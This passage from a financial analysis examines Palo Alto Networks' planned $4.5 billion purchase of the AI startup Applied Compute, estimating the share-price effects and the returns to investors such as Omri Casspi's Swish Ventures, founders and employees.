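Palo Alto's shares rose nearly 10 percent in the regular session on 18 November and more than 8 percent after hours, Riley reported. The regular-session rise came before either announcement, so investors may have been anticipating good results but could not have been reacting to them. Palo Alto published its results at 4:05 p.m. New York time, after the market had closed, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palo Alto Networks Q1 2027* (2026).

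Only the after-hours rise followed the news. After-hours trading is thin, so a few orders can move the price a long way. The first reports on the share price also conflicted, as AktienCheck noted less than an hour after the results.

Investors learned of the results, the higher forecast and the acquisition within minutes of one another, so the change in the share price reflected all three. Economists usually measure the effect of an acquisition by comparing how the buyer's shares move when the news comes out with how the rest of the market moves. This method works only if nothing else important happens at the same time.

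Palo Alto was worth about $275 billion that day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palo Alto Networks to Acquire Applied Compute for Secure AI Models* (2026), so an 8 percent rise adds $22 billion, nearly five times the price of Applied Compute. For the deal alone to explain the rise, investors would have had to decide within a few hours that a startup bought for $4.5 billion was worth more than $26 billion. A few may believe that, given Arora's claim that the new business could outgrow cybersecurity. But if investors thought Palo Alto had bought Applied Compute for half its true value, the gain would be $4.5 billion, or about 1.6 percent. The results and forecast probably account for most of the rest.

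Good results do not always lift the shares, though. Moadel (2026) reports in *Palo Alto Sinks 8% Despite 34% Revenue Growth, CrowdStrike Falls 3%* that Palo Alto beat revenue estimates in September 2026, but its shares fell 8 percent. The company's new revenue forecast for fiscal 2027 was 2.6 percent above what analysts expected. The November forecast was also 2.6 percent above expectations, but that time the shares rose about as much as they had fallen in September.

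Profit margins are a simpler explanation for the difference than Applied Compute. SiliconANGLE considered them the likely cause of the September fall. Palo Alto's adjusted operating margin in the quarter to July was 29.6 percent, down from 30.3 percent a year earlier. In the October quarter it rose to 30.7 percent from 30.2 percent.

Palo Alto had also announced an acquisition alongside its results a year earlier, in November 2025, when it reported earnings above expectations and said it would buy Chronosphere. The shares fell about 3 percent after hours. Parameter blamed the acquisition, while Asianet Newsable blamed a revenue forecast that was at best in line with expectations. The share price alone cannot show which explanation was right.

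## Who gains from the fast exit, and how much?

Applied Compute's founders and employees probably own more than half of the company, so they would receive the largest part of the $4.5 billion. Investors from 2025 should make the most per dollar. Money invested at a $500 million valuation would grow about sevenfold at the agreed price, while the November 2026 investors would gain 38 percent, or 25 percent if their valuation was pre-money. These figures are calculated from the funding rounds because the individual stakes are not public.

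### Omri Casspi and Swish Ventures

Press coverage of the winners has centered on Omri Casspi, the first Israeli to play in the NBA, who now runs the venture firm Swish Ventures. Globes reported on 19 November that he had invested in Applied Compute in its early stages through a seed fund, an opportunity fund for follow-on investments, and a special purpose vehicle.

Globes first published the story in Hebrew as *פאלו אלטו מסדרת לעומרי כספי אקזיט מהיר* ("Palo Alto arranges a quick exit for Omri Casspi"), in which Vaizberg (2026) wrote that Casspi "may" enjoy a significant return. The English version, published about an hour and a half later, opens with the claim that the purchase "has provided" him with a profitable exit. The Hebrew wording is safer, since nobody has been paid yet.

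The early investment is well supported. Applied Compute's launch announcement, *It's time to get specific* (2025), names Casspi among the company's backers. Globes estimated from the rise in Applied Compute's valuation that Swish could make "tens of millions of dollars", but did not know how much the firm had invested.

Neither Swish nor CTech, the English edition of the Israeli business daily Calcalist, has publicly confirmed that figure, although CTech has covered Swish's funds in some detail. Israel National News' *Omri Casspi set for major windfall from Palo Alto acquisition* (2026) repeated the estimate later the same day, but it follows the Globes story too closely to add independent support.

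### Why use three vehicles?

A seed fund pools money that outside investors, called limited partners, commit in advance, and the venture firm spreads it over several very young companies. Swish raised $63 million for its seed fund and planned to back around 10 startups with $5 million to $7 million each, according to CTech's *Omri Casspi*. Putting $20 million into one company would mean giving up several others, and fund contracts often forbid such concentration.

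Each funding round dilutes early investors who do not buy more shares, and keeping the same stake can become expensive when a startup does well. To keep a 1 percent stake in Applied Compute through the last two rounds, an investor would have had to pay about $800,000 in April 2026 and $3.5 million in November.

An opportunity fund pays for those later purchases. According to Globes' *Omri Casspi closes $100m Swish Opportunity Fund*, Swish's fund has $100 million for about eight investments averaging $10 million, and it lets the firm maintain its holdings as companies raise more money. CTech's *Omri Casspi raises $100 million follow-on fund* reported that Casspi told Calcalist most of the money came from existing investors who wanted to keep supporting the portfolio. He also said Swish wanted to lead some of the later rounds, according to Ynet News' *Omri Casspi expands Swish Ventures with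 $100M fund*.

An SPV is a legal entity that raises money to buy shares in a single company. A venture firm may set one up when a startup offers it more shares than its funds can take, or when some limited partners want to invest more in that startup than they do through the fund. Each investor chooses whether to join the deal, and the SPV has no other holdings to offset a loss. In December 2025, Globes estimated that Swish had about $100 million in such investments outside its funds.

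Investors in different vehicles can earn very different returns from the same startup, because the vehicles buy at different times. Swish completed its opportunity fund in December 2025, after Applied Compute's first two rounds, so that fund probably bought its shares in April or November 2026, at a valuation of $1.3 billion or $3.25 billion. Only the seed fund, and perhaps the SPV, could have bought at the low prices of 2025.

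### What would an early investment be worth?

An investor who put $1 million into Applied Compute in October 2025 at a post-money valuation of $500 million, the unconfirmed press figure for that round, would have bought 0.2 percent of the company.

If the $3.25 billion valuation was post-money, the November 2026 investors bought 10.8 percent of the company, which reduced everyone else's stake by the same proportion. That round alone would have reduced the investor's 0.2 percent to about 0.178 percent, worth $8.0 million at the agreed price.

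The April round diluted the stake by a further 6.2 percent, to 0.167 percent, worth $7.5 million. If Applied Compute had also created new employee shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, the investor would own 0.151 percent, worth $6.8 million.

The same method gives a rough value for each round as a whole. The table assumes that every valuation was post-money, that the October round raised $60 million of new money, and that nobody sold shares between rounds. It leaves out new employee shares.

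| Round | Invested | Share of company bought | Share left at the sale | Value at $4.5 billion | Multiple of money invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $20 million | 20% | 14.7% | $663 million | 33 |
| October 2025 | $60 million | 12% | 10.0% | $452 million | 7.5 |
| April 2026 | $80 million | 6.2% | 5.5% | $247 million | 3.1 |
| November 2026 | $350 million | 10.8% | 10.8% | $485 million | 1.4 |

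The June investors put in 4 percent of the money Applied Compute raised and would receive more than a third of the investors' proceeds. The estimate in the June row also depends on its assumptions. If the $100 million valuation was pre-money, those investors bought 16.7 percent of the company, and their shares would be worth about $553 million.

Applied Compute lists Benchmark, which led that round, and Benchmark partner Victor Lazarte as separate backers. The other investors it named in October 2025 were Sequoia, Lux, Hanabi, Neo, Definition and Elad Gil, and in April it also named Greenoaks, another venture firm. The shares Kleiner Perkins bought when it led the April round would have roughly tripled in value in just over seven months.

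Sequoia may gain twice, because it is also an investor in Swish. Globes' *Omri Casspi’s Swish Ventures closes $250m fund* (2026) lists Sequoia among the backers of Swish's third fund, and CTech lists it among the backers of the opportunity fund. Its gain through Swish depends on which vehicles it invested in.

#### Is "tens of millions" plausible for Swish?

Swish's usual investment sizes provide a check on the estimate. If its seed fund invested $5 million in October 2025 and its opportunity fund invested $10 million in April 2026, the $15 million would become about $69 million, a profit of $54 million. Applied Compute did not name Swish among its April investors, though the list ended with "and more". If the opportunity fund instead bought in November, when Swish did take part, the total profit would be about $37 million.

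Globes' estimate is reasonable, but it could be far too high or too low, depending on how much Swish invested and when. If Swish invested only $1 million in October 2025 and $10 million in November 2026, it would make about $10 million. If it invested $5 million in the June 2025 round, that investment alone would earn a profit of about $160 million. But Casspi would have needed a quarter of a $20 million round led by Benchmark, which seems unlikely.

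Most of this profit would go to Swish's limited partners. Venture firms commonly keep about 20 percent of their funds' profits, so Swish might keep $10 million of a $50 million gain. Swish's terms are private, and a firm usually collects its share only after the fund as a whole has repaid its investors.

The sale could still matter a lot to such a small firm. A $5 million investment in October 2025 would return about $38 million, or 60 percent of the $63 million seed fund. The same payout would matter little to a venture firm that manages several billion dollars.

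### The November investors

At the agreed price, the investors who put in $350 million in November would gain about $135 million, or 38 percent. If the $3.25 billion valuation was pre-money, they would instead gain $87.5 million, or 25 percent.

A gain of either size within months would please most investors, but venture investors generally hope to multiply their money several times, because many of their other investments fail. Anyone who bought in November expecting Applied Compute to become a $30 billion company may be disappointed. Gil, Lux, Hanabi, Kleiner and Swish also held earlier shares, so they make a large gain on those as well as a modest one on the shares they bought in November.

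The November investors also have the least protection if Palo Alto's share price falls before closing. If the number of shares is fixed and the price drops to $250, their part of the payment would be worth about $359 million, a gain of $9 million. The October 2025 investor's $1 million would still be worth $5.6 million.

### Do liquidation preferences change the split?

Applied Compute's investors probably hold liquidation preferences, which would let them get their money back first instead of taking their percentage of the price. Under ordinary terms, these preferences would total at most the roughly $510 million they have invested.

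The investors' right to take their money back instead of their share of the sale price matters in a poor sale. If Applied Compute sold for $1 billion, the November investors' 10.8 percent would be worth $108 million, so they would take back their $350 million instead. The April investors would also do better to take back their $80 million. That would leave $570 million for the remaining owners, who hold about 84 percent of the company and would have received $837 million if the investors had no such right.

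At $4.5 billion, the November investors would get $135 million less by asking for their money back than by taking their percentage of the sale. They paid the most per share, so every other group should take its percentage too.

The result could still change if the November investors negotiated a less common term, a preference worth more than they put in. A preference above about 1.4 times their investment would pay them more than their percentage stake would. At 1.5 times, for example, they would be entitled to $525 million.

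Participating preferred shares would cost the other owners far more, because holders get their investment back first and then also share in the rest. If only the November investors had that right, they would receive about $797 million instead of $485 million. Applied Compute has not published its share terms, but with so many willing investors, it had little reason to grant such rights.

Ordinary preferences could also matter again if Palo Alto's shares fell far enough. At $230 a share, a fixed number of shares would be worth about $3.07 billion, and the November investors' percentage of that would be worth $331 million. They might then claim their $350 million preference in stock instead, depending on whether the merger agreement values the shares at the reference price or at a price near closing.

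### Founders and employees

If the table's assumptions are right, investors own about 41 percent of Applied Compute. The other 59 percent, worth about $2.65 billion, belongs to the founders, the employees and perhaps a few advisers. Any new shares issued to employees since 2025 would raise the 59 percent and lower the investors' 41 percent.

The division of shares among Patil, Garg and Li is not public. Startups often set aside 10 to 20 percent of their shares for staff. If employees hold 15 percent, they would receive $675 million, an average of $6.75 million each for 100 people. The three founders would then hold about 44 percent, or roughly $660 million each if they split it equally.

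Employees' gains vary widely around the average. Early employees usually receive more shares, and at a lower price. Many staff hold options, which let them buy shares at a price set when they joined, so they gain only the difference between that price and the sale price. Someone hired in October 2026 might make little from the purchase, so Palo Alto would need to offer new stock awards to keep them. Founders and employees may have to keep working at Palo Alto to earn part of the money.

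### Is it an exit yet?

Applied Compute's owners have not yet reached an exit, the point at which investors can turn a private stake into cash or tradable shares. The purchase has not closed, and the owners may be unable to sell their Palo Alto shares until between August and October 2027.

Even then, the limited partners may not get cash, because venture funds often hand shares of a listed company to their investors, who decide when to sell. A fund that distributes Palo Alto shares would record a successful exit on that day, but each investor's final return would depend on the later share price.

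The sale would be unusually quick by any of these dates. Applied Compute raised its first money in June 2025 and agreed to sell 17 months later. The deal would close 20 to 22 months after that first funding, and the first sales of Palo Alto shares would come after 26 to 28 months. As a rule of thumb, venture-backed startups that find a buyer take about five to seven years from first funding. Chronosphere agreed to sell to Palo Alto about six years after its founding in 2019.

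Palo Alto has bought a startup this young before. Koi, an Israeli security company founded in 2024, had raised $48 million when Palo Alto bought it for an estimated $400 million, according to CTech's *Palo Alto Networks completes $400 million acquisition of Koi*. Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced the completion on 14 April 2026. The price was about 8 times what Koi had raised, close to the 9 times for Applied Compute. Both startups sold AI-related technology that Palo Alto wanted quickly, though two purchases are too few to establish a trend.

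A faster exit raises an investor's yearly return. If the $1 million invested in October 2025 becomes $7.5 million by August 2027, the return will be about 200 percent a year. If the same gain took six years, it would be about 40 percent a year. Venture firms also like to show early results when they raise their next fund, and investors who get their money back sooner can reinvest it sooner.

By selling early, Applied Compute's owners also give up most of any later increase in its value. If the company were worth $20 billion by 2030, $15.5 billion more than the purchase price, they would gain only about $250 million of that increase through the 1.6 percent of Palo Alto they will receive, provided they had kept every share.
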